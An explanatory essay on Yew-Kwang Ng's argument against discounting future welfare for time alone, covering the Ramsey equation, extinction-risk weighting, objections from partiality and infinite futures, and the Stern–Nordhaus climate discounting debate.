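# Yew-Kwang Ng's case against discounting future welfare for time alone

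## Three reasons to give the future less weight

Yew-Kwang Ng, born in Malaya in 1942, is a welfare economist who was a professor at Monash University in Australia for many years. Welfare economics studies how policies and institutions affect how well people's lives go. Ng holds that a society judging its policies should count a unit of welfare the same whenever it occurs. In his view, society may give future welfare less weight only because it is less likely to occur, since humanity could die out first.

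When economists compare costs and benefits that fall at different dates, they usually reduce the later ones by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. In *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, Ng (2010) calculated that, at 5% a year, receiving $100 every year for ever, starting 201 years from now, is worth less than 12 cents today. He finds a rate of about that size hard to reject when the $100 stands for consumption, but he objects to treating future happiness in the same way.

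### Ng's account of welfare

Ng uses "welfare" to mean net happiness, or enjoyment minus suffering. Ng (2018) defended two related views in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, the first Atkinson Memorial Lecture at Oxford. Welfarism is the belief that only the welfare of individuals matters in the end. Utilitarianism adds that everyone's welfare counts equally in the total.

Many economists would rather work with preferences. John Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, argued that moral judgments should rest on informed preferences rather than on actual preferences or happiness. Ng (1999) replied in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences also support moving from informed preferences to happiness. Someone may want strangers to do well without being any happier when they do. A planner who adds up preferences would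 then count the strangers' welfare twice, once for the strangers themselves and again through the person who wishes them well.

Little of the argument about time depends on defining welfare as happiness. In a footnote to a 1991 paper, Ng remarked that readers need only accept that welfare is one of the things that matter. Someone with a broader idea of a good life can substitute that for happiness and still ask whether its timing makes a difference. Ng also uses "utility" and "welfare" interchangeably where the difference between what people prefer and what makes them happy does not affect the point.

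Ng built this case over about three decades. In *What should we do about future generations?* (1989), he defended total welfare as the impartial standard for comparing possible futures, but allowed that people may choose to be partial where their own interests are at stake. *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious* (1991) contains the formula for humanity's expected welfare. In *Infinite utility and Van Liedekerke's impossibility* (1995), he addressed a puzzle about endless futures. He held that neutrality between dates requires indifference when a finite number of welfare levels swap dates, but not when infinitely many do.

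Ng argued directly against discounting in a working paper, *Intertemporal Impartial Welfare Maximization* (2002), and in its journal version, *Intergenerational Impartiality* (2005). Between the two, he restated the case for happiness over preference in *From Preference to Happiness* (2003) and wrote about the environment in *Sustainable development* (2004), where he argued that people damage the environment too much mainly because they ignore the costs they impose on others living now, so even full concern for their grandchildren would barely reduce the damage. The climate paper appeared online in 2010 and in the journal's 2011 volume. *The Importance of Global Extinction in Climate Change Policy* (2016) and the Oxford lecture followed.

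### Richer, uncertain, later

Discounting means giving a future benefit less weight than the same benefit would have now. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defines the discount factor for a future date as the most consumption worth giving up today in return for one extra unit at that date. A society that would pay at most 60 cents now for a dollar's worth of goods in ten years has a ten-year discount factor of 0.6. The discount rate is how fast the factor falls each year, in this case about 5%.

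Consumption here includes goods without a market, such as clean air, if economists can put a reasonable price on them. One can also ask the same question about welfare, namely how much happiness a society should give up today for one more unit of happiness later. The two answers may differ, so each question needs its own rate. The consumption discount rate, r, applies to goods and money, and the welfare discount rate, δ (delta), applies to welfare.

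People may discount the future for any of three reasons. They may expect future people to be richer, so that an extra dollar will benefit them less. They may doubt that the benefit will ever arrive. Or they may think a benefit counts for less just because it comes later. Ng accepts the first reason for discounting dollars and the second for discounting anything, but he rejects the third altogether.

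It is easy to confuse how uncertain a harm is with how far in the future it is. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished the two in *The Further Future* (1983), using the example of a radiation leak. He wrote that at a discount rate of 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (Exact compounding gives about 300 million, which barely weakens his point.) Someone might defend giving the later deaths less weight by predicting that medicine will have found a remedy by then, so the same leak would probably kill far fewer people. Parfit answered that this is a different reason, because it concerns how likely the deaths are and doesn't settle how much they matter if they happen.

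### The Ramsey equation

Economists usually organize the choice of r around an equation that goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The letter g stands for the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value to them of an extra dollar if η = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2.

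The equation follows from how much an extra dollar in year t adds to the total that the planner is trying to maximize. A quantity that falls steadily at a yearly rate x shrinks to e^(−xt) of its starting level after t years, where e is about 2.718. As consumption grows at rate g, the happiness that an extra dollar buys falls at rate ηg, so in year t it is e^(−ηgt) of what it is today. The planner also gives welfare in year t a weight of e^(−δt). The dollar's weight is the product of the two, e^(−(δ+ηg)t), which falls at a yearly rate of δ + ηg.

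If η = 2, g = 2% and δ = 0, welfare has the same weight in every year, but the consumption discount rate is still 4%. After a century people consume about 7.4 times as much as today, and an extra dollar adds about one fifty-fifth as much to their welfare (7.4 squared is roughly 55). A project that delivers a million dollars' worth of goods in 100 years is therefore worth about $18,000 now, but a project that spares people a certain amount of pain in 100 years is worth as much as one that spares people the same amount today.

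Applying the 4% to the pain as well would mean giving it less weight because the sufferers own more things. A related mistake is to convert the million dollars into happiness, allowing for how rich the recipients will be, and then discount that happiness at 4%. This counts growth twice and reduces the $18,000 to about $335. In the Oxford lecture, Ng says that objective benefits (consumption and income) should be discounted at the rate r, and subjective benefits (utility and welfare) only at δ. He calls the distinction fairly well known and doesn't claim it as his own.

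Equal concern for future welfare is therefore compatible with a steep discount on future goods. Ng takes happiness surveys as evidence that η is well above 1, because extra consumption seems to add little to happiness once people are comfortable. At η = 3 and 2% growth, r is 6% even when δ is zero.

The growth term reduces the weight of future consumption only if people get richer over time. If consumption per person shrank by 1% a year, then with η = 2 the term would be −2%, and a dollar would count for more the later it came. Greaves points out that the standard framework also treats everyone alive at a given time as equally well off, and considers this simplification far from harmless. A poor farmer a century from now may have less than a rich taxpayer today, and the 4% discount would then give the farmer's dollar less weight when it should get more. Ng knowingly accepts another simplification,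 that the same consumption yields the same utility in every period. He grants that many economists reject it, but keeps it as a starting benchmark because, he argues, any change is hard to detect and could go in either direction.

In the lecture, Ng also gives a shorter argument for discounting money. A dollar put in the bank or into a machine becomes 1 + r dollars next year, so a dollar due next year is worth less than a dollar in hand. Happiness cannot be invested in this way to yield more happiness later.

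The remaining term, δ, combines two of the three reasons. Pure time preference, ρ (rho), which Ng sets at zero, gives welfare less weight only because it comes later. The survival-risk rate, h, reflects the yearly chance that humanity dies out and the welfare never exists. So δ = ρ + h, and the full equation is r = ρ + h + ηg.

Ng's notation makes it easy to confuse pure time preference with survival risk. He rejects pure time preference but usually keeps the letter δ, using it for survival risk alone. A reviewer of the climate paper suggested setting δ to zero and giving survival risk its own symbol. Ng conceded that this might be more appropriate but kept his symbols. (In the 1991 paper, survival risk is r, the letter that the Ramsey equation uses for the consumption rate.) Separate symbols are useful because two economists can both write δ = 0.1% when one is taking an ethical position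 and the other is estimating the odds of extinction.

The table shows what each ground does alone over 100 years. The figures for h and ρ are purely for illustration.

| The only ground at work | Weight of a dollar's worth of goods | Weight of a unit of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Growth (η = 2, g = 2%) | 0.018 | 1 |
| Survival risk (h = 0.1%) | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Pure time preference (ρ = 0.1%) | 0.905 | 0.905 |

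### Weighting by probability

The bottom two rows are identical, so the arithmetic alone cannot distinguish survival risk from pure time preference. Ng bases the distinction on the theory of rational choice. He holds that when outcomes are uncertain, it is rational to weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest expected total. In the 2002 working paper he applies this to society as a whole. He argues that impartiality requires counting the welfare of future generations equally with ours, and that rational choice then requires multiplying every welfare level by the probability that it will occur.

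The calculation, which the 1991 paper gives in full, goes as follows. Let W(t) be the total welfare of everyone alive in year t, supposing that humanity is still there. Ng takes this to be average welfare times the number of people. Let P(t) be the chance, as seen from today, that humanity survives to year t. Year t then contributes P(t) × W(t), and adding up the years gives

expected total welfare = the sum, over all years t, of P(t) × W(t)

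(The 1991 paper has an integral, which is the same sum taken over continuous time.) If the risk of extinction is h in every year, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − h, through two with probability (1 − h)², and through t years with probability (1 − h)^t. For a small h this is very nearly e^(−ht), and the formula becomes

expected total welfare ≈ the sum, over all years t, of e^(−ht) × W(t)

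Small yearly risks of extinction compound, because humanity must survive every earlier year to reach a later one. At h = 0.1%, a figure Ng considers much too high, the chance of surviving a century is about 90%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37%. The 1991 paper also converts the rate into a life expectancy, which under a constant risk is 1/h, or 1,000 years here. At the same rate, humanity has an even chance of dying out within about 693 years. Life expectancy is longer than this because it is an average, and a few very long survivals pull it up.

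The constant rate is an assumption, and Ng considered two alternatives. Humanity might be in special danger for the next thousand years and fairly safe afterwards, or quite safe until the sun gives out and then almost certainly doomed. He found no strong enough reason for either. He thought a steady decline in the chance of survival was a more fitting expectation given how little anyone knows, and noted that it makes the mathematics far easier. In the climate paper he allows that the rate may vary with the estimated risk. If the danger is concentrated in the next few centuries, the chance of survival levels off after that, and the distant future keeps much more weight than it would under any constant h. The formula with P(t) still applies in this case, but P(t) can no longer be simplified to e^(−ht).

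Extinction is also just one of the things that can prevent a future benefit. A dam may crack, or a cure may make a vaccine pointless, as in Parfit's radiation case. Ng's principle covers these risks too, since it requires weighting all welfare by its probability, but they differ from project to project and follow no common yearly rate. Extinction would end all later human welfare at once, so it can appear in the formula as a single factor on everything.

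Without any discounting, an endless future can contain infinite welfare, and a planner can't rank two policies by totals that are both infinite. Ng argued in 2004 that weighting welfare by the chance of survival also removes this difficulty. It does so only if welfare, W(t), grows at a lower yearly rate, i, than the rate h at which the chance of survival falls. If i is greater than h, the weighted total is still infinite. Ng therefore needs the further premise that welfare cannot grow exponentially forever. The 1991 paper supports this premise by arguing that the matter within reach, even at the speed of light, can sustain only a limited number of people and amount of brain tissue.

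In Ng's phrase, the weights "operate like discount factors", but they favour no generation because the rule behind them does not refer to dates. Suppose a treatment available today has a 90% chance of relieving some pain. An impartial planner counts nine-tenths of the relief, without any bias against the patient. If the annual extinction risk h is 0.1%, relief that will happen in a hundred years if humanity survives gets almost the same weight for the same reason. If the planner learned that humanity was certain to survive the century, the later relief would get full weight. Under a pure time preference ρ of 0.1%, its weight would stay at 0.905 whatever the planner learned. Evidence about asteroids or wars can change h but not ρ.

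Ng used this to answer the complaint that discounting sets up a "dictatorship of the present," in which people far enough in the future have no say. He granted that under his formula the welfare of people in the very far future has no significant effect. But he meant dates as remote as a trillion to the trillionth power centuries away, when there is almost no chance that anyone will be alive, and he saw no dictatorship in giving almost no weight to people so unlikely to exist. This is a good answer for weights that come from h, but it wouldn't justify adding a pure time preference of 1% a year. At that rate, people 500 years away would count for less than a hundredth as much as people today, even if they were certain to exist.

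## Why lateness alone should not count

In the climate paper, Ng gives the argument against pure time preference in only a few sentences. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. A society judging a policy that will affect many generations should take the standpoint of all of them.
2. From that standpoint, what matters is people's welfare.
3. A unit of welfare is no larger or smaller for coming at one date than at another.
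4. So equal welfare deserves equal weight at every date, and ρ = 0.

Ng rejects a negative ρ for the same reason he rejects a positive one. It would favour later generations merely for being later.

This conclusion long predates Ng. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, traces it through Ramsey to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, and finds that many economists today treat it as an axiom. It seems hard to explain why curing someone's headache should be worth more in one year than in another, if everything else about the person is the same.

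### Impatience and dates

Most people would rather enjoy something this year than next. Ng thinks this preference may be myopic or otherwise irrational. Even if impatience made sense within one life, society would have no reason to copy it, because long-run social choices take welfare from some people and give it to others.

Ng doubts in general that people's preferences track their happiness. In *Yew-Kwang Ng on ethics and how to create a much happier world*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), he argues that evolution gave people some preferences because they help with reproduction, whether or not they make anyone happier. His example is wanting children, but impatience could have a similar origin.

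Someone who thinks that satisfying preferences is good in itself has more reason to respect impatience. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019) grants that, on this view, a person's wish to have a pleasure sooner carries some weight, even if the wish is arbitrary. But this doesn't apply to choices between generations, where the earlier and later pleasures would go to different people.

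Greaves also reports an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen that doesn't start from impartiality. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life is surely the better outcome, since it is better for Sarah and worse for no one. But if it contains 10% more welfare and comes 100 years later, a planner using ρ = 1% would value it at about 40% of the earlier life, and so would choose the outcome that is worse for the only person affected.

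If the rule applies to the past as well as the future, a death 500 years ago was about 150 times as bad as a death today (at ρ = 1%), which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people will regret choices they made with full information. Greaves's example is Ben, who gives a doughnut 60% less weight for each day he has to wait. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday (weight 0.4) to two on Wednesday (2 × 0.16 = 0.32). By Wednesday he no longer discounts either day, and wishes he had chosen the two. Greaves doesn't think this is as bad as it could be, because Ben never tries to reverse his decision while he still can. His regret is awkward for a defender of pure time preference, but Sarah's case seems more damaging.

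### Would future people deserve more?

In *Why We Should Negatively Discount the Well-Being of Future Generations* (2024), Matthew Price argues that later welfare should count for more than present welfare, because we have greater reason to benefit people who are more morally deserving and should expect future people to be more deserving than us. Many readers will doubt that desert matters. Price replies that anyone choosing a discount rate must do so under moral uncertainty, and that a negative rate remains a live option even for a moderate sceptic.

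This reasoning conflicts with the second step of Ng's argument, but it doesn't treat dates as mattering in themselves. It weights welfare by desert, so it would support a positive discount rate if people were getting morally worse. A welfarist gives desert no weight of its own, though rewarding good behaviour may still be useful if it makes people happier.

Justifying a permanently negative rate also requires a much stronger prediction than that our descendants will be somewhat better people. At −0.1% a year, welfare in 5,000 years would get about 150 times the weight of welfare today, before any allowance for survival risk. If h is also 0.1%, it exactly cancels the negative rate, and the weights no longer decline as Ng requires to keep the expected total finite.

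### Favouring one's own generation

The first step, that society should take the standpoint of all generations, is more controversial. Parents may put their own children ahead of strangers. The American economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a generation may similarly favour itself, and that morality does not require full impartiality. He was objecting to zero pure time preference in general, not to Ng in particular.

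Andreas Mogensen (2022) defends this idea in detail in *The only ethical argument for positive δ* (δ is written ρ here). He notes that the zero rate is not just a utilitarian view, since John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference. But he thinks philosophers have been too quick to infer a zero rate from everyone's equal moral status. One can care more about one's wife than about a stranger without believing the stranger has a lower status. The reason for caring more is agent-relative, meaning that it depends on the chooser's relationship to the person affected.

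Mogensen calls the version he examines "discounting for kinship". The next generation consists of our children (or nephews and nieces) and the one after that consists of our grandchildren. We may be less partial to each later generation as the family connection weakens, so time is a rough proxy for how closely we are related to future people.

Parfit raised two objections to using this idea to support an ordinary discount rate. One is that special relationships make no difference when an act inflicts grave harm. Mogensen answers with the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Many people think this is permissible, but the reasons against diverting it seem much stronger if the one is your own child. Large policies also change who will be born, so it is unclear whether they harm people centuries from now who would not otherwise have existed.

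Parfit's other objection was that kinship would require the rate to decline over time. Mogensen finds this unconvincing too, but I think the arithmetic is a serious problem for a constant rate. At ρ = 1.5%, someone living 500 years from now counts about 1/1,800 as much as someone alive today. Few people who favour their families would give a living stranger so little weight, and it is hard to see why a distant descendant should matter less than a stranger.

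Family ties also connect each of us to only some of the people who will live. A future stranger is no less important to me than a present one, so kinship gives me no reason to discount the future stranger's welfare. Mogensen accepts that this limits the argument for individuals, but suggests that this limit matters much less for decisions that concern the global community, such as climate policy. Everyone now alive may share collective reasons to favour the generations closest to them.

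In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference for Wellbeing*, Beard and Kaczmarek also argue that moral concern should decline over time, partly because of special duties and partly for other reasons, such as equality.

The partiality that Ng allowed in 1989 affects what people choose to do, but does not change the impartial ranking of futures. Greaves reports a similar reply to Arrow from Parfit and others, who point out that one can value future welfare as much as present welfare without accepting a duty to maximize the total.

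It matters in practice whether a government states its partiality towards people alive now openly or builds it into a discount rate on welfare. Suppose it rejects a flood barrier that would mostly help people in the next century. On Ng's approach, it would have to admit that the barrier would do more good overall and that it preferred to spend the money on people alive now. If it discounts future welfare instead, it will conclude that the barrier does little good. Defenders of discounting can reply that their formula is meant to rank policies after allowing for permissible partiality, not to measure overall good. But then a steadily falling weight seems like the wrong formula, because a generation that simply favours itself would give extra weight to its own members and equal weight to everyone born later.

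Discounting by date treats people alive today unequally. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) rejects the usual contrast between current and future generations, since the two overlap. At ρ = 1%, a year of happiness 60 years from now has a weight of 0.55. A child who is ten today will be seventy then, so the planner gives that year of the child's life little more than half the weight of an equally happy year for someone who is seventy now. Crooked Timber's *Discounting and impatience with overlapping generations* goes further, concluding that a society that always treats everyone alive as equals must treat everyone now and in the future as equals. Because each generation overlaps with the next, there is no point at which the society could start to give people less weight.

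### How much would the present have to save?

A zero rate might still require too much sacrifice from people today. The book chapter *Positive Social Time Preference* calls the implications of a zero rate, taken literally, either absurd or extremely radical. Arrow calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, a zero rate would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income. Greaves observes that this is in one way harder to accept than the utilitarian demand that the rich give most of their wealth to the poor, because the beneficiaries would already be richer than the people making the sacrifice.

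Whether the demand is really that large depends on the economy and on η. In a simple model with steady growth and a constant population, capital (K) has to grow as fast as consumption, so people save gK each year. Each unit of capital earns a return of r. If these earnings are a share α of all income, total income is rK/α, and therefore

saving rate = gK ÷ (rK/α) = αg/r

When saving is optimal, the return r equals δ + ηg, by the Ramsey equation. If δ is zero, r equals ηg and the saving rate simplifies to α/η.

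If all income comes from accumulated capital, α is 1 and the economy grows only because people save. With η = 1.5, the saving rate is then two-thirds, close to Arrow's figure. But owners of capital receive roughly a third of income in rich economies, and better technology raises incomes even without extra saving. The table shows how much these two facts change the saving rate. Its last two columns assume growth of 2%.

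| η | α = 1, δ = 0 | α = 1/3, δ = 0 | α = 1/3, δ = 0.1% | α = 1/3, δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 22% | 22% | 15% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% | 16% | 12% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 11% | 9% |

With technical progress and η = 2, impartiality requires a saving rate of 17%, compared with 12% for a planner with a δ of 1.5%. The difference is real, but the sacrifice is hardly absurd. Technical progress limits the required saving, as does the fact that extra consumption benefits people less when they are already rich. Survival risk has almost no effect on it, at least at 0.1%, and Ng thinks the true risk is at least ten times smaller.

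One shouldn't choose a high η just to get a comfortable answer, since η is supposed to describe how much people benefit from consumption. Ng does have separate evidence for a high value, from happiness surveys. He concludes that if consumption were all that was at stake, people today should be less willing to invest for the future than many economists suppose. If the demand to sacrifice for the future still seemed too great, Ng's 1989 position would let the present generation decline part of it without pretending that future welfare matters less.

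### Futures without an end

Suppose humanity never dies out. One policy gives every generation one unit of welfare, and another gives every generation two. Both totals are infinite, and Vallentyne (1994), in *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality*, asked whether utilitarians have any way to choose between the policies. A positive discount rate makes both totals finite, and many economists have taken this as a reason to discount future welfare.

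Endless futures can also be compared without discounting. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method that ranks one future above another if its running total of welfare eventually stays higher. A future with two units per generation therefore ranks above a future with one. But this method conflicts with the strictest form of neutrality between dates.

To see the conflict, imagine a future in which even-numbered generations each have one unit of welfare and odd-numbered generations have none. Now give generation 1 a unit as well. This is better for generation 1 and worse for no one, so the second future is plainly better. But both futures contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so rearranging the dates can turn the first into the second. If rearranging dates never makes a difference, the two futures must be equally good. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on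 Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) credits this basic inconsistency to Van Liedekerke, whose work Ng answered in 1995.

Ng argued that utilitarians never needed such a strict form of neutrality. Swapping the welfare of two generations leaves the total unchanged, even if it is done a million times. But no finite number of swaps can turn the first future above into the second, and the combined effect of infinitely many changes of zero is mathematically indeterminate. Ng kept a weaker form of neutrality, indifference to finite rearrangements. This still excludes pure time preference, because with any ρ other than zero it would matter which of two generations had the better life.

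Running totals can't rank two futures that take turns being ahead for ever. Mathematicians can prove that some complete ranking respects finite swaps and every improvement that harms no one, but only with proofs that don't describe it. Even someone who finds this intolerable has little reason to adopt a discount rate of the usual size. Greaves cites the economist Partha Dasgupta's reply that an arbitrarily small positive rate, even 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year, would avoid the technical problem.

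Ng's more practical answer is to weight future welfare by the probability that humanity survives to experience it. This keeps the expected total finite as long as welfare grows more slowly than h, the yearly risk of extinction. If welfare stays at W per year, the total is W/h, or 1,000 years' worth at h = 0.1%. If welfare grows at a yearly rate i, the total is W/(h − i), so growth of 0.05% a year doubles it to 2,000 years' worth. This weighting would also fail if the yearly risk fell so quickly that humanity had some chance of surviving for ever, unless welfare dwindled.

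### A dictatorship of the present?

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky thinks that discounting, even at a very low rate, is unfair to the far future. In *Sustainable development: equal treatment of the present and the future?* (2010), she restated two axioms she had published in the 1990s. The first rules out any ranking of futures that disregards everyone after some date (a "dictatorship of the present"), and the second rules out any ranking that disregards the welfare of any finite number of generations (a "dictatorship of the future").

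Any discounted sum violates the first axiom if there is a limit to how much welfare each generation can have. Suppose that welfare lies between 0 and 1 in every year and that δ = 1%. If one policy is ahead of another by one unit of discounted welfare at about year 460, later years cannot reverse that lead, because their combined weight is less than one. At 0.1% the date is about year 6,900, and there is such a date for every positive discount rate. Ranking futures by their long-run average has the opposite fault, because no finite number of generations can affect it.

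Chichilnisky's solution adds a discounted sum of welfare to a separate term for welfare in the very long run, so both the present and the distant future can affect the result. She proved that, under some regularity conditions, every continuous ranking that satisfies her axioms has this form.

Ng (2003), in *Appropriate discounting of future utilities need not be the dictatorship of the present*, called her argument ingenious but said it handled infinity improperly. He thought her additional term gives people at extremely remote dates more weight than their tiny chance of existing justifies.

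I think the disagreement is mostly about whether the axioms are meant for a world that lasts for ever or one that may end. Chichilnisky's model assumes the world lasts for ever, which avoids having to plan around an unknown final date. In such a world h is zero, so any discounting would be pure time preference, and Ng would object to it too. If humanity may die out, the mathematical result still holds, but it is much less clear that "dictatorship" is the right word for it.

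In 2020, Chichilnisky joined the economists Peter Hammond and Nicholas Stern in defending discounting for extinction risk. (Stern had led the British government's review of the economics of climate change.) They imagined an impartial planner who chooses without knowing whose life the planner will have. If the number of people is fixed, impartiality means an equal chance of being each of them, but this is impossible with infinitely many people, since equal chances would add up to either zero or infinity. They therefore gave everyone the same chance conditional on that person's generation coming into existence.

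They proved that this is possible exactly when the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. If there are also limits on how good or bad a life can be, expected total welfare is finite too. The planner should then maximize it, weighting each generation's welfare by its chance of existing. Ng had defended these weights, and the proof derives them from impartiality between people.

The same work also suggests how Chichilnisky's long-run term could fit with probability weighting. If there is some chance that humanity never dies out, the planner can interpret the term's weight as that chance. The weight would then be one more probability rather than the extra weight Ng had objected to.

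The theorem assumes that no policy can change the risk of extinction. This simplification is reasonable for deciding how much weight each generation should get, but Ng has to drop it in his argument about climate change, because there he asks how much reducing that risk would be worth.

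## Ng between Stern and Nordhaus

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government called for immediate, deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. He estimated that stabilizing the climate would cost around 1% of world income, while carrying on as before would be like losing at least 5% of world income every year, forever. William Nordhaus, an American economist who had built early models combining the climate and the economy, favoured a "climate-policy ramp", with modest cuts first and deeper ones later. Greaves traces the disagreement almost entirely to their discount rates.

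Ng uses the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg, to compare Stern, Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist who, like Nordhaus, reviewed Stern's work in 2007.

| | δ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |
| Weitzman | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% |

Stern's row needs a qualification. Economists usually attribute a discount rate of 1.4% to him, based on growth of 1.3%, and Ng himself uses 1.4% in an example. But growth varied between Stern's scenarios. *Stern and the critics on discounting* (Quiggin 2006) gives typical growth rates of 1.5% to 2%, which put r between 1.6% and 2.1%. Ng's figure is at the top of that range.

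A million dollars due in 200 years is worth about $62,000 today at 1.4%, $15,700 at 2.1% and $58 at 5%. Ng's paper gives $59,618 at 1.4% and $35 at 5%, which exaggerates the gap. Even Stern's rates greatly reduce the present value of distant money. Quiggin points out that at 2.1%, a dollar a year for a million years is worth less than $50 now.

In the table, Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates are 3.4 percentage points apart. The difference in δ accounts for only 1.4 points of this, and the difference in η accounts for the other 2. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and changed nothing else, his rate would still have been 4.1%. So someone can agree with Stern about impartiality between generations and still be closer to Nordhaus on the value of future goods, which is roughly Ng's position.

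In *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), Stern's team denied that their case depended mainly on this arithmetic. They said it rested first on a detailed study of physical impacts such as floods and extreme weather, and they called models that add up damage over centuries "grossly simplistic". That is a fair warning about the models. But a government can't decide how much to spend now on preventing physical impacts from a list of them alone. It also has to weigh present costs against later harm somehow.

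### Reading the rate off the market

For Nordhaus, the discount rate on goods is the observable return on investment after inflation, and he cited figures clustering around 6%. A million dollars invested at 6% grows to about $339 million in a century. If a government, out of concern for people living a century from now, instead puts the money into a climate project that returns 2%, those people get about $7.2 million worth of benefits and are much worse off.

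This argument doesn't require pure time preference, because someone who cares equally about every generation has just as much reason to prefer the $339 million. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish critic of climate policy, has similarly argued that many unfunded projects in poor countries offer better returns than cutting emissions.

Nordhaus also thought Stern's numbers didn't fit together. With a market return of even 4%, growth of 1.3% and η = 1, δ would have to be 2.7%. Keeping δ at 0.1% would require η = 3. Quiggin suggests that Nordhaus's own high δ was a residual from this kind of exercise. In earlier work with Joseph Boyer, Nordhaus had set η at 1 for technical convenience and wanted r to be at least 4% to match market data, so only δ was left to adjust. On this reading, Nordhaus was fitting a model to the economy rather than claiming that later people matter less.

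Greaves's answer to the argument about returns depends on how the money would otherwise be used. Suppose an impartial planner's r is 2%, the market return is 6%, and a flood barrier would return 3%. Building the barrier is better than consuming the money now, but investing it at 6% is better still. A gap like this can arise because society saves too little. The barrier should then be judged against the market return if it would displace another investment, and against the Ramsey rate if it would displace consumption.

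The comparison with $339 million also assumes that somebody will reinvest the proceeds for a century and then give them to the people climate change has harmed. Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, notes that no substantial market exists for collective decisions over a century or two, and that even pensions extend only four or five decades ahead. Severe warming could also destroy capital, and repairing the environment later may cost far more than anyone now expects.

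Private returns leave out harm to other people. If a factory earns its owners 6% but its smoke costs the neighbours the equivalent of 2%, it returns only 4% to society. If most environmental damage happens because polluters don't pay for it, as Ng argued in *Sustainable development*, a pollution tax would reduce the damage whatever discount rate the government used. But this works better for smoke than for carbon dioxide, because many of the people warming will harm are not yet alive.

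It is also unclear which market return to use. Quiggin reports that American shares have historically returned about 7% a year after inflation, but government bonds only about 1%. Standard models cannot easily explain why shares have returned so much more. Recent bond returns of 1% to 2%, with consumption growing at a similar rate, would fit η = 1 and no pure time preference. For climate policy, the choice of return depends on when cutting emissions helps most, because an extra dollar is worth more in bad times. If it helps most in futures where the economy does badly, it works like insurance and the bond rate is the better guide, whereas if it helps most in rich futures, the appropriate rate is closer to the return on shares.

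Nordhaus's last objection was political. He accused Stern of taking the "lofty vantage point of the world social planner", and Weitzman called Stern's approach paternalistic. Market rates reflect how much people are willing to save, so perhaps a democratic government shouldn't replace their choices with its own ethics. Beckerman and Hepburn, in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, complain that Stern ignored agent-relative ethics. They think this view is close to public attitudes around the world and would justify a positive rate.

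People not yet born have no say in today's markets. Greaves contrasts the economist Stephen Marglin, who thought a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens, with Arthur Pigou, who called government the trustee for unborn generations. She also reports the reply that Stern was contributing to a democratic debate, not overruling its result. Stern asks whether voters would be entitled to harm children knowingly for present pleasure. This seems a good answer to the claim that saving behaviour settles what future welfare is worth. Nordhaus's point about better investments still holds wherever those investments are available and their proceeds would reach the same people.

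### Why Ng accepts about 5%

Ng agrees with Stern that ρ is zero, and his survival-risk rate h is lower than Stern's. Yet he accepts a discount rate of 5% to 6% on future consumption, almost all of which comes from η. That rate on its own would rule out strong immediate action on climate change.

An example based on Quiggin's figures shows how much the choice of η matters. Suppose people have $7,000 a year now and will have $100,000 in 2100, and that δ is zero. At η = 1, giving up $70 each today is worthwhile if it raises every income in 2100 by about $1,000, because 1% of income counts the same at any level. At η = 2, the later gain has to be about $17,000. At η = 3, no gain is large enough, because people with $100,000 are already so close to the maximum welfare that consumption can give them.

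Ng has two reasons for thinking that η is greater than 1. The first is that with η = 1, happiness would rise without limit as consumption rose, and no human being is capable of infinite happiness. The second is the evidence from happiness surveys, which he thinks applies especially to society as a whole, since any gain from having more than others cancels out.

These reasons give only weak support to a value as high as 3. The elasticity measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, not how small the benefit is. If an extra dollar adds very little today and just as little in a century, the growth term is zero. Stern finds estimates of η "all over the place", and cites Richard Layard, another economist who studies happiness, for a value of around 1. Layard compared people with different incomes, so his estimate includes the gains in status that Ng wants to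 remove, but it shows that happiness data don't all support a high value.

A high η also gives great weight to futures in which people are poor. Steady growth of 2% makes people about 7.2 times as rich in a century, and at η = 3 the discount rate (with δ = 0) is then about 5.9%. But if there is a 1% chance that consumption per person will instead be half what it is today, the rate falls to about 2.5%. An extra dollar would be worth eight times as much in that future as it is now, so the 1% chance contributes about 30 times as much to the dollar's expected value as the other 99% does. At η = 1, the same chance would lower the rate only from 2% to 1.9%. Ng's 5% therefore depends on being very confident that people will get richer.

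Ng doesn't expect people to get richer at this pace for ever. Growth of 2% for 10,000 years would multiply output by about 10⁸⁶, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. He defends a discount rate of about 5% only for the next couple of centuries. If growth then slows towards zero, the growth term shrinks with it and r falls towards h.

### Experts and governments

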